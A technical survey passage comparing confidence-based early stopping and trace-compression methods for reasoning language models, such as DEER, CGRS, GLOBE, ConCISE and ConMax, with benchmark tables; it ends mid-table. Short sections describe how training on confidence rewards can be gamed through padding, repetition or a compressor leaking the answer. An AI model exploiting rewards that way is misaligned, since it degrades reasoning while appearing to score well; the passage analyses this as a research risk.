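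Scoring each step's influence on the answer can also help identify which steps to remove. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), removing up to half of the steps with the lowest "True Thinking Score" preserved most of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model's accuracy on MATH, while removing those with the highest scores quickly lowered it. Unlike the perplexity test in *CRISP*, this test checks whether the model still answers correctly. But copying could affect both results, because a step that merely states the answer may receive a lot of attention and strongly influence the final response even if earlier steps did all the reasoning.

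## Stopping once the answer is confident

Stopping the model early can reduce the computation used to write a trace, which deleting steps afterward can't do. However, the decision to stop has to be made without the rest of the trace. Many methods interrupt the model partway, draw a trial answer, and measure how confident the model is in it. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, list several ways to decide when to stop: confidence thresholds, entropy monitors, checks on whether the answer has stopped changing, and trained stopping rules.

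### Trial answers at "Wait"

DEER, short for Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning, applies a threshold to the top-token probability. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, treat "Wait" as a sign that the model has finished one line of thought and is about to start another. Their method works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes "Wait".
2. The software replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a short trial answer.
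3. The software averages the top-token probability over the trial answer's tokens.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the software adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its response. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer, and the model carries on from "Wait".

For a trial answer of n tokens, the score is:

answer confidence = (1/n) Σ p₁

Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24, each digit is one token, and the threshold is 0.95.

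| Trial answer | "4" | "0" | "8" | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the first "Wait" | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.88 | Continue |
| At the second "Wait" | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Stop |

The model already had the right answer at the first "Wait", so the text between the two trials only made it more confident.

The later version of DEER uses the geometric mean, according to PaperNotes' *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, a summary of that version. The change hardly matters for short answers (the first trial above would score 0.87 instead of 0.88), but it can matter a great deal for long ones. If 19 tokens have a probability of 1 and one has 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.955, which passes, while the geometric mean is 0.89, which doesn't. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with programming tasks, where the many predictable tokens in a trial answer, such as those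 in a closing line that returns a variable, dilute the few that matter.

The case for stopping early came from an experiment on AIME 2024. Yang and colleagues cut a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model's traces at points between 20% and 90% of the way through and made the model answer. For about 75% of the questions, at least one cut gave the right answer, and for 36.7% a cut in the first half did. Stopping at the best point for every question would have reduced computation by 40% and raised accuracy by 11%. These figures are an upper limit on what a stopping rule could achieve, because finding the best point requires knowing the right answer, and a model that changes its answer several times may be right at one of the cuts by luck.

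The next table gives DEER's results for four sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model, averaged over MATH-500, AMC 2023, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024. Yang and colleagues measured length in words.

| Model size | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, DEER | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 34.1% | 36.9% | 31% |
| 7 billion | 51.9% | 57.6% | 30% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.3% | 43% |
| 32 billion | 70.5% | 74.6% | 37% |

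Surprisingly, stopping early raised accuracy at every model size. Some of the gain probably comes from traces that would never have produced a usable answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model finds the right answer, gets a different result when it checks by a second method, and keeps checking until it reaches its length limit. The smallest model also scored only 5.6% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, so many of its answers must have been missing or unreadable to the grader. The individual tests are also small. With early stopping, the 14-billion-parameter model answered three more of the 30 questions correctly on AIME 2024 and two fewer of the 40 on AMC 2023.

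The choice of trigger word affects both length and accuracy. Using "Alternatively" instead of "Wait" raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.6%, but reduced length by only 31%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to longer passages between triggers, which give the model more complete reasoning to answer from. Another likely reason is that fewer trials give a wrong answer fewer chances to pass. "Wait" divided the average trace into about 34 passages and "Alternatively" into about 10. If each trial had an independent 2% chance of passing a wrong answer, at least one would pass in 50% of traces with 34 trials and 18% of traces with 10.

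The 2026 conference version by Yang and colleagues covers 11 models and ten tests. They report that their method shortened chains of thought by 19.1% to 80.1% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

### Overconfident trial answers

Other researchers have had worse results with DEER on the Qwen3 models. According to PaperNotes, Yang and colleagues found that DEER raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 70.0% to 76.7% and shortened traces by 30%. When Huang, Lin and colleagues reran DEER on the same model and test in *Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Language Models via Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression*, accuracy fell from 68.9% to 56.7% and traces were 40% shorter.

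One possible explanation is that, for Qwen3 models, Yang and colleagues' code stops only if the model also writes the end-of-thinking marker unprompted after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500 and found that the marker alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence threshold alone. If the rerun left out the marker condition, it would have stopped too early, which fits its shorter traces. The two groups also decoded differently, with Yang and colleagues' first version using one greedy run per question and Huang and colleagues sampling three.

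The marker can also fail. QwQ-32B sometimes keeps reasoning after the software inserts it. In the first version's tests, DEER shortened that model's output by 24%, with three more errors.

### Other signals and other responses

*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) avoids writing a trial answer. After each paragraph of reasoning, it adds the end-of-thinking marker, usually followed by "Final answer:", and measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. It then removes the added text and lets the model continue. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one token.

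EAT doesn't require the entropy to be low. It stops once the entropy has settled, which it judges from a running mean M and a running variance V:

M ← (1 − α)M + α × entropy

V ← (1 − α)V + α × (entropy − M)²

With α at 0.2, V reflects roughly the last five paragraphs, and the model stops when V, corrected for its starting value, falls below a threshold. EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 than a fixed token limit for every question, without losing accuracy. On MATH-500, it performed about as well as a DEER-style confidence score that needed five tokens of a trial answer.

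EAT saves little on questions that the model can't solve, because the entropy often doesn't settle and the trace runs to the limit. Wang and colleagues' main results for GPQA Diamond cover only questions that the model eventually answers correctly more than 80% of the time. A deployed system can't select those questions in advance, so its savings would be smaller.

A small model can also be used to compute the entropy from a larger model's trace. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to determine when to stop a 70-billion-parameter one, and a local 4-billion-parameter model to do the same for Claude 3.7, whose full reasoning was visible to customers. Newer Claude models don't expose the raw trace, so outsiders can't apply this method to them.

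Huang and colleagues' method, Certainty-Guided Reflection Suppression (CGRS), lets the model continue but discourages it from rechecking. At each blank line, it draws a trial answer and calculates:

certainty = 1 − (average token entropy of the trial answer) / log V

Here V is the vocabulary size. If the certainty C is above a threshold δ of 0.9, the software blocks words such as "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" at each following token with a probability of:

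p = (C − δ) / (1 − δ)

At a certainty of 0.95, the software blocks the words half the time. This threshold is much looser than it looks because log V is large, at 11.9 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. If a model is evenly split between two one-token answers, its entropy is 0.69 nats and its certainty is 0.94, so the software still blocks the words 42% of the time. The same trial answer would score 0.50 under DEER, far below DEER's threshold.

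A looser threshold may do less damage here because blocking a word is a milder step than ending the trace. Across seven models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, CGRS used 18.5% to 41.9% fewer tokens, and average accuracy changed by −3.0 to +3.0 points. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 models on the same four tests as the DEER table. Each cell gives average accuracy, with the token reduction in brackets. Dynasor asks for an answer at regular intervals and stops when several in a row match.

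| Model | Full trace | DEER | Dynasor | CGRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | 68.0% (43.0%) | 70.4% (23.8%) | 72.5% (38.1%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% | 68.2% (41.6%) | 75.2% (23.0%) | 75.9% (29.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 74.4% (38.8%) | 76.1% (17.8%) | 80.8% (25.4%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.2% | 80.0% (25.8%) | 75.0% (27.4%) | 79.2% (31.2%) |

*Confidence-Aware Reasoning* (Zhang, 2025) combines early stopping with pruning. The method splits the trace into blocks at "Wait" and scores each block by its length-normalised probability. If a block scores below a low threshold (set under 0.6), the method discards it, samples several replacements, and keeps the most confident one. If a block scores above a high threshold (set between 0.7 and 0.9), the method generates a trial answer and ends the reasoning if that answer's score passes a stricter threshold of at least 0.9.

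For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36.7% to 46.7% and cut the average trace from 4,205 tokens to 2,283. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 28.3% with 48% fewer tokens. QwQ-32B's traces were 36% to 45% shorter, but it answered about one fewer question correctly on each of AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. The savings may be overstated, because the algorithm counts only the tokens in the blocks it keeps, though the model also generates the discarded ones.

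Many of the low-confidence blocks Zhang shows are fragments such as "Wait, no" and "Wait, but". Removing them saves few tokens directly, but it may steer the model away from another round of checking, much as CGRS does.

### When the same confidence means less

Using a fixed threshold means assuming that a given confidence is equally good evidence throughout a trace. In *GLOBE*, Peng, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by replaying complete traces for tool-calling tasks, in which a model has to choose a function and fill in its arguments. They generated trial answers at "Wait" and "Actually", and whenever the end-of-thinking marker became one of the five most likely next tokens. A trial answer passed if its average top-token probability was above 0.9.

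The share of trial answers accepted fell from 29% at 100 to 200 tokens to 13% at 600 to 700, but the quality of the accepted answers did not decline over that range. Beyond 800 tokens, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 78% to 45%. The average confidence of all trial answers, including rejected ones, stayed near 0.80, so a system that monitored only confidence would not detect the change. The late figures may be imprecise, since some of the groups behind them could contain as few as 25 trials.

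Part of the explanation may be that "Wait" and "Actually" triggered more of the later trials. Overall, about 80% of accepted answers were correct when the end-of-thinking marker triggered the trial, compared with 61% for "Wait" and 57% for "Actually". But even if "Actually" had triggered every later trial, these averages would lower the share of correct answers only to about 57%, so something else probably contributed.

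A likely cause is that easy questions tend to finish early, leaving harder ones. Suppose a right trial answer passes the threshold 30% of the time and a wrong one 10%. If half of all trial answers are right, then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, of the accepted ones are right. If the remaining questions are hard enough that only a fifth of trial answers are right, the share falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.08), or 43%. The threshold separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases, but in the second, most of the accepted answers are wrong. Late in a trace, the model may also have already stated a wrong answer, which it can then copy with high confidence.

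Early confidence isn't always a good sign. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2026) finds that correct traces often reach a confident answer early, while incorrect ones tend to run long. But *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng et al., 2026) finds that committing to an answer early and using the remaining tokens to justify it strongly predicts flawed reasoning. Both patterns can occur because a model may settle on an answer early when it has solved an easy question or when it has guessed at a hard one, and confidence alone may not distinguish these cases.

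GLOBE deals with the late trials by giving them up. While the model writes, a separate embedding model turns each passage of at least 80 characters into a vector of length 1, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. If u₁, u₂ and so on are these vectors, the step from one passage to the next is:

s_j = u_{j+1} − u_j

A reversal is a step that partly undoes the one before, which means that the dot product of s_j and s_{j+1} is negative. After four reversals, GLOBE draws no more trial answers. It then ends the reasoning once there have been at least eight reversals and the trace has made little overall progress:

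|u_J − u₁| / Σ |s_j| ≤ 0.14

The left side is the distance between the first and latest passages divided by the length of the path between them. In one example, a model searching for gardens in London alternated between setting the category to "Park" and leaving it open. After ten passages there had been eight reversals and the ratio was 0.127, so GLOBE stopped the trace at 311 tokens and the model made a correct call. Without GLOBE, the model repeated itself until it reached its token limit and never made the call.

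On average across two models and five tests, GLOBE cut tokens by 49.7% and running time by 51.0%, and scored 80.58% against 80.04% for full traces. On GSM8K, it corrected 29.8% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's wrong answers and made 0.94% of its right ones wrong. Because the model got nearly every question right, each rate comes to about a dozen questions out of 1,319.

Most of the savings came from the geometric rule, which ended 1,032 of those 1,319 traces in one run. Removing it raised token use by a factor of 2.6 for the Qwen model on three tests. Removing trial answers raised token use by only 19% and lowered average accuracy by 1.0 point.

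The geometric rule may be partly a length limit. Peng and colleagues show that if all passages were equally similar, every step would be a reversal and the rule would stop the trace at the tenth passage. They also show that the ratio must fall below 0.14 once the path is long enough, because two points on a sphere of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart. They compare the rule with DEER and two other stopping rules, but not with a plain cut-off after a fixed number of passages. That comparison would show how much the geometry adds.

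### Repeated answers and hidden states

Another approach needs no token probabilities and stops when trial answers agree. Dynasor compares answers from successive points in the trace. Wang and colleagues tested a version that draws K answers at the same point and stops when few enough of them differ.

For a one-token answer, agreement estimates much the same thing as confidence. If the top answer has a probability of 0.95, the chance that 16 independent samples all give it is 0.95^16, or 44%. Agreement has an advantage for longer answers because different wordings can count as the same answer and the model can reason a little more before each one. But the estimate is rough when K is small. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the rule worked well only with at least 16 answers at each point, and generating them took so many tokens that it defeated the purpose of stopping early.

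Dynasor avoids that overhead by drawing only one answer at a time, but a stable answer can still be wrong. In the rerun, it nearly matched the full trace's accuracy for Qwen3-8B but lost 7.2 points for Qwen3-32B.

*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes a probe, a small neural network trained to predict directly from the model's hidden states (its internal activations) whether an intermediate answer is right. Such a probe could in principle learn that high confidence late in a trace deserves less trust. Wang and colleagues accept that it could outperform EAT if it generalised well, but it needs examples with known answers and access to the model's internals. *LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) also bases exit decisions on hidden states, and Nagle and colleagues' TERMINATOR learns the exit point from data instead of using a fixed threshold.

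### The cost of trial answers

Each trial answer uses tokens that don't appear in the final trace. On AIME 2024, DEER's traces for the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 3,639 words, with one "Wait" about every 113 words. That is roughly 32 trials per question. If each trial took 20 tokens, the trials would take about 640 tokens, about a quarter of the 2,668 words saved (counting each word as one token). Drawing 16 answers at each point would take about 10,000 tokens, more than the full trace.

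Running time depends on more than the number of tokens. The software has to pause the trace to draw a trial answer or draw one alongside it, and it may have to reprocess the earlier text unless the server has stored the results. Yang and colleagues measured 43.4% to 47.3% less delay with DEER on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, even when it drew trial answers one after another. In their conference poster, they report a further gain from drawing trial answers while the main trace continues.

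Peng and colleagues reran DEER and got less favourable results. The table gives average tokens per question, excluding trial answers, and total running time for the test. CommonsenseQA is the everyday-knowledge test described earlier.

| Model and test | Tokens, full trace | Tokens, DEER | Time, full trace | Time, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, CommonsenseQA | 1,939 | 743 | 5,009 s | 2,053 s |
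| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GSM8K | 1,761 | 1,240 | 3,475 s | 2,631 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, tool calling | 962 | 581 | 4,888 s | 4,964 s |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, role-play | 1,368 | 1,233 | 7,775 s | 9,515 s |

In the tool-calling test, DEER removed 40% of the tokens and still took slightly longer. A shorter trace is therefore weak evidence of a saving unless the study also reports time or counts the trial tokens. GLOBE keeps this overhead low by limiting trials to 20 tokens and running few of them. On three tests with the Qwen model, it averaged at most 1.36 trials per question, and discarded tokens made up at most 5.4% of the output.

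### Skipping the reasoning

The earliest exit is before the reasoning starts. *The Zero-Step Thinking* treats the choice between reasoning and answering directly as a harder version of early exit, since there is no trace to judge. A system could get a direct answer first and start a chain of thought only if the model's confidence in it was low. The model can't inflate that confidence by copying a result from its trace, because it hasn't written one yet. But the system should predict whether reasoning would help, which low confidence alone doesn't show. If the model would get a question wrong either way, low confidence triggers a long trace that still ends in a wrong answer.

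On some tests, a confidence gate is of little use because the model scores almost as well without reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 96.3% on GSM8K using 189 tokens per question, compared with 96.7% and 1,761 tokens with full reasoning. DEER scored 96.1% with 1,240 tokens, so turning reasoning off would have been better. But in a test where the model had to store and retrieve information over long conversations, its score fell from 55.0% to 34.5% without reasoning. Turning the mode off also doesn't remove all working, because 189 tokens leave room for a short solution in the visible answer.

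A useful gate has to do better than choosing at random which questions get a full trace. Huang and colleagues' results allow a similar check of stopping rules because they include NoThinking, which prompts the model to skip its reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, NoThinking saved 69.5% of the tokens and scored 61.0%, compared with 75.3% for full traces. Using it on a random 60% of questions would save 41.6% of the tokens, the same as DEER, with an expected accuracy of 66.7%, compared with DEER's 68.2%. The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of random choice at the same saving, in percentage points.

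| Model | DEER | Dynasor | CGRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +3.7 | +1.6 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.5 | +4.6 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +3.2 | +0.1 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.2 | −0.4 | +4.7 |

CGRS clearly beat random choice for all four models. DEER's advantage was smaller, and Dynasor had almost none for the two largest models. Differences of a point or two could be due to chance, because AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 together have only 70 questions but make up half of each average. DEER might also do better with the extra marker condition for Qwen3.

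## Training models on confidence-compressed traces

A stopping rule has to monitor the model's reasoning on every new question. With training, developers do most of the work once, by shortening a set of traces and training a model on them. The model then writes shorter traces by itself. ConCISE, ConMax and Li and colleagues' "[SKIP]" training all take this approach, but they use confidence at different points in the process.

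### ConCISE

Qiao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, attribute much of the length of traces to two patterns of needless reflection. In "confidence deficit", a model rechecks a correct step because its confidence in that step is too low. In "termination delay", it keeps checking after it has reached and verified an answer. They give each step i an internal confidence c_i and a threshold t_i, and assume that the model writes a reflection step next whenever:

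c_i < t_i

They suggest that the threshold rises sharply once the model has an answer, so even high confidence may not be enough to make it stop.

ConCISE intervenes while the model writes a trace:

1. The model writes its next step.
2. If the step contains any of 14 keywords, such as "wait", "alternatively" or "verify", the software discards it and adds a random phrase from a pool of 20, such as "Therefore" or "The reasoning holds". The model then writes the step again.
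3. The software adds the words "So, I'm" and calculates how likely the model is to continue with "confident", "sure", "pretty confident" or "pretty sure".
4. If that probability exceeds 0.5, the model gives a final answer. The trace ends if the answer matches the known correct one. Otherwise the model carries on.

The score in step 3 is:

P(confident) + P(sure) + P(pretty) × [P(confident | pretty) + P(sure | pretty)]

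Suppose the model gives "confident" a probability of 0.30, "sure" 0.15 and "pretty" 0.20, and would follow "pretty" with "confident" or "sure" 90% of the time. The score is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.63, which is high enough to request an answer. In an earlier version of ConCISE, Qiao and colleagues ended the trace based on this score alone, without comparing the answer to the correct one.

Their worked example is the equation 3x − 2 = 7, which the original model solves in seven steps.

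| Original step | With ConCISE |
|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Kept |
| Adds 2 to both sides to get 3x = 9 | Kept |
| "Alternatively", moves all terms to one side and gets 3x = 9 again | Removed |
| Divides by 3 to get x = 3 | Kept, with "Therefore" in front |
| Substitutes 3 for x and gets 7 | Kept |
| "Wait", checks again with a graph | Removed |
| States the final answer | Kept |

In the example, confidence after the second step is 0.33, below the threshold of 0.50, and adding "Therefore" raises confidence to 0.67. After the substitution, confidence is 0.78. The trace ends because this is above ConCISE's threshold of 0.50, although it is below the model's own raised threshold of 0.90.

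The method is less precise than the example suggests. The substitution step begins "Let's verify", so the keyword rule would flag it too, and the model would have to rewrite a useful check. The rule would also flag a geometry step that reflects a point across a line.

### Results of fine-tuning on ConCISE traces

Qiao and colleagues had each model write its own shortened traces for 2,000 MATH training questions that had been answered correctly under greedy decoding. They then trained the models in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the shortened traces. SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, teaches it to prefer each shortened trace to the longest of several correct traces for the same question. The table gives accuracy before and after SimPO.

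| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Average reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 85.4% → 84.3% | 82.2% → 83.6% | 29.2% → 30.4% | 34.5% → 35.4% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 93.1% → 92.1% | 90.8% → 91.0% | 54.2% → 48.3% | 51.0% → 48.0% | 46% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 93.2% → 93.3% | 93.6% → 93.0% | 62.9% → 55.9% | 51.1% → 51.7% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6% → 95.5% | 93.4% → 93.0% | 73.3% → 71.6% | 60.6% → 57.6% | 50% |

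Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier tests, and the larger losses were all on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Supervised fine-tuning had milder effects. It shortened the 7B DeepSeek model's responses by 35% and left its AIME accuracy at 52.1%, but it shortened Qwen3-8B's responses by only 8%.

Confidence may not be responsible for all of the shortening. OverThink, a baseline that uses no confidence score, samples eight traces, picks the shortest correct one, and keeps only the first recheck after the answer. With SimPO, it also halved the length of Qwen3-8B's responses, with an average accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 79.4% for ConCISE. Both methods used the same long traces as rejected examples, so preference training could explain much of the shortening. On the 7B DeepSeek model, ConCISE shortened responses by 46%, compared with 32% for OverThink, but its average accuracy was a point lower.

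On the hard problems of AIME 2024, supervised fine-tuning of the 7B model with the stopping rule alone cut tokens by 10% and kept accuracy at 54.2%. Inserting phrases alone cut tokens by 25%, with accuracy at 51.3%. The three-point gap could be chance, even with eight samples per question, because the test has only 30 questions. Lowering the stopping threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced AIME accuracy more, from 52.1% to 45.8%. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to training traces that ended at the first answer, without enough checking. If they are right, at least some of the rechecks after an answer are worth keeping.

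Running ConCISE directly on the untrained 7B model, without access to correct answers, gave about the same accuracy as training with SimPO but shortened responses less. Across the three mathematics tests, the untrained model averaged 77.2% accuracy with 39% shorter responses, while the trained model averaged 77.1% with 47% shorter responses. The 1.5B model gained more accuracy from training, scoring 66.1% instead of 63.1%.

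### Does low confidence cause the rechecking?

The theory behind ConCISE is circular for the part of the trace before the first answer. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of confidence there. They infer low confidence from the appearance of a reflection step, then use low confidence to explain the step. Since the threshold can also change from step to step, the theory could fit almost any trace.

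The "So, I'm" score can't supply what is missing. In the earlier version's tests, the score stayed close to zero until the first answer, even though the traces led to correct answers, so the values of 0.33 and 0.67 in the equation example must be illustrative.

Measured from the first answer onward, the score is fairly low at the answer itself, jumps after the first recheck, and averages 0.95 by the time the model stops. This fits termination delay, since the model often continues at scores well above 0.5. But it also suggests that the first recheck is useful, because the model is much more confident afterwards. The score may also partly reflect position in the trace, because Qiao and colleagues chose the wording based on how often models write "I'm confident" late in their reasoning.

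The phrases may also work for a simpler reason. After "Therefore", a conclusion is a more natural continuation than "Wait", regardless of the model's confidence in the previous step. A model could even give "Wait" a probability near 1 just because it often writes "Wait" at similar points. A better test would measure the top-two gap or the probability of the intermediate result just before each recheck, then compare it with the same measure at similar steps that the model didn't recheck.

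Even after the best phrases, the model still wrote a reflection step about 20% of the time (above 20% in the earlier version). Qiao and colleagues take this as a sign that necessary checks survive. However, they measured the rate only on questions the model had answered correctly, and they do not report whether the surviving checks followed mistakes. Those checks could just as well be unnecessary ones that the phrases failed to suppress.

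### ConMax

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ConMax*, train a separate model, the compressor, to rewrite traces. It reads a question x and a full trace, then writes a shorter trace ẑ. A frozen reasoning model, whose parameters stay fixed, scores the result using the correct answer y:

S_answer = (1/|y|) Σ log p(y_i | x, ẑ, earlier answer tokens)

S_trace = (1/|ẑ|) Σ log p(ẑ_j | x, earlier trace tokens)

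reward = S_answer + β × S_trace

Here |y| and |ẑ| are the numbers of tokens in the answer and the short trace, and β is 1.2. The first term is high if the frozen model can easily predict the correct answer given the short trace. The second is high if the short trace resembles what the frozen model would generate.

The compressor learns through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. It writes eight versions of each trace, and training makes the versions that score above the group's average more likely. The compressor's prompt calls for a concise version that keeps the in-depth reasoning, the corrections and the exploration of alternatives, but the reward contains no term for length.

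Hu and colleagues used the trained compressor to shorten about 9,000 correct traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They then fine-tuned ordinary Qwen2.5 models on either the full or the shortened traces. The table gives averages over five math and science tests.

| Model | Accuracy, full traces | Accuracy, ConMax traces | Tokens, full traces | Tokens, ConMax traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
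| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.5% | 39.2% | 6,075 | 4,238 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2% | 53.5% | 8,603 | 4,906 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1% | 59.6% | 6,481 | 4,593 |

The 7B model generated 43% fewer tokens and lost 0.7 points, while the other two generated about 30% fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, the 7B model gained 2 points with half as many tokens. On GPQA, which differs most from the mathematical training data, accuracy rose by 6.4 points for the 3B model and fell by 4.1 points for the 14B model.

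The only other baseline was the same kind of compressor without reinforcement learning. It shortened traces far too much, and the 7B model trained on them scored 38.1%, worse than before any fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues did not compare ConMax with random deletion or with choosing the shortest of several correct traces, so it is unclear how much the confidence reward helps beyond moderate shortening by any method.

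### Leaked answers and bland text

The compressor has usually seen the answer in the full trace, so it could raise its reward by copying the answer into the short trace. Suppose the answer is one token and the frozen model otherwise gives it a probability of 0.5. If an early mention raises the probability to nearly 1, S_answer rises by almost 0.69. The trace term is supposed to discourage such unsupported jumps, but the penalty is small. If the frozen model gives the early mention a probability of only 0.01, its log-probability is −4.6. Spread over a 200-token trace, that lowers the reward by about 0.03.

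Hu and colleagues report no test for leaked answers, such as masking every mention of the answer before scoring. Indirect evidence suggests that the traces contain more than answers. Fine-tuning on them raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45.1% to 53.5% and its average response length from 765 tokens to 4,906, which training on bare answers would be unlikely to do. But a trace that gives the answer early and then justifies it could still go unnoticed.

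Because S_trace is an average, the compressor could raise it by adding bland, predictable text that contributes no reasoning. The answer term, the prompt, and a small penalty for moving away from the compressor's original behaviour guard against this. Using Qwen2.5-7B, Hu and colleagues varied the reward to see how its two terms interact.

| Reward | Accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer term only (β = 0) | 51.4% | −50% |
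| Both terms, β = 0.5 | 51.9% | −54% |
| Both terms, β = 1.2 | 53.5% | −43% |
| Both terms, β = 2.0 | 52.2% | −41% |
| One average over the trace and answer together | 51.2% | +5% |

The clearest problem is in the last row, where the trained model wrote more than the original. A trace often has thousands of tokens and an answer fewer than a hundred, so a single average over both mostly rewards predictable traces. Keeping the trace and answer terms separate fixes this. The evidence for a β of exactly 1.2 is weaker, since accuracy went up and down between 0.5 and 2.0. Hu and colleagues also chose the value using the same tests as their main results, so the 0.7-point loss may be larger on new tests. Adding an explicit reward for shortness lowered accuracy and barely changed the savings.

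### When a model's own confidence is the reward

The trace term in ConMax has the same form as a reward that other researchers have used to train models without access to correct answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several such rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and found that accuracy rose at first and later fell with all of them. They argue that training on confidence strengthens whatever preferences the model already has, which helps when the preferred answer is right but reinforces the error when it is wrong.

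The type of failure depended on the reward formula. Rewarding the average log-probability led to repetition, because padding can raise the average. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short outputs, because that probability is a product of token probabilities and any extra token lowers it.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on programming problems with four confidence rewards, including the average log-probability and the average top-two gap. Between steps 10 and 100, average response length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. Repetition rose, and words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent. With a reward for correct programs instead, responses stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

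Some of the confidence rewards improved accuracy early in training, but accuracy then levelled off or fell. With the entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 16.6% at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 with the correctness reward. The top-two gap reward also hurt performance in mathematics, where the share of AIME 2024 questions answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Training a model to be confident can therefore make its traces much shorter by removing reasoning that it needs.

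According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy works only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence tracks correctness. ConMax is better protected than these methods because its reward includes the correct answer and the compressor can't raise the frozen scorer's confidence by changing the scorer. Its training lasted only 206 steps, so it is unclear whether these protections would hold in longer training.

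### Training a model to write [SKIP]

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on about 70,000 traces shortened by step entropy, whose advantage over random deletion is in dispute. This supervised stage teaches the model to write the "[SKIP]" marker itself instead of a predictable step. A second stage uses GRPO on 10,000 of these problems, with a reward that adds up four terms:

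| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | +2 |
| Share of steps skipped | +1 for at least 80%, +0.5 for 50% to 80% |
| More than 100 "[SKIP]" markers | −1 |
| Response longer than 3,500 tokens | −1 |

The next table shows accuracy at each stage and the average length of the reasoning.

| Test | Original | Supervised stage | Both stages | Tokens, original | Tokens, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
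| GSM8K | 78.54% | 78.47% | 79.15% | 298 | 168 |
| MATH-500 | 88.17% | 85.92% | 85.00% | 3,704 | 2,439 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.33% | 56.67% | 57.14% | 15,843 | 6,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 35.71% | 30.00% | 33.33% | 18,203 | 10,750 |

Li and colleagues report that models trained on compressed traces used 35% to 57% fewer tokens than the original models. The largest saving, on AIME 2024, came with a loss of about 6 percentage points in accuracy. That loss may be understated, because the trained model's reported score of 57.14% is not possible on a 30-problem test. The score matches 16 correct out of 28, compared with 19 out of 30 for the original model.

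Without the two penalties, the model was rewarded only for correct answers and for the share of steps it skipped. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 51.00%, and its responses became longer than the original. The model could raise its share of skipped steps by writing more "[SKIP]" markers. Adding the limit of 100 markers restored accuracy to 85.00%, and adding the length penalty then reduced the token count further.

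The full reward still has a weakness on hard problems. A correct answer that takes more than 3,500 tokens without skipping any steps earns 1 point (2 − 1), the same as a short wrong answer with 80% of its steps skipped. The reward may therefore do little to encourage the model to attempt problems that need long reasoning. The training data also contained few such problems, because Li and colleagues removed any sequence longer than 4,096 tokens.

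Writing "[SKIP]" is also harder than reading it, because the model has to reach the next result without writing out the steps in between. This may explain part of the lost accuracy, though the GSM8K results show that the model can do this on easy problems.

### Effects on useful checking

The three methods teach different habits, and none of them relies on confidence alone.

| | ConCISE | ConMax | [SKIP] training |
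|---|---|---|---|
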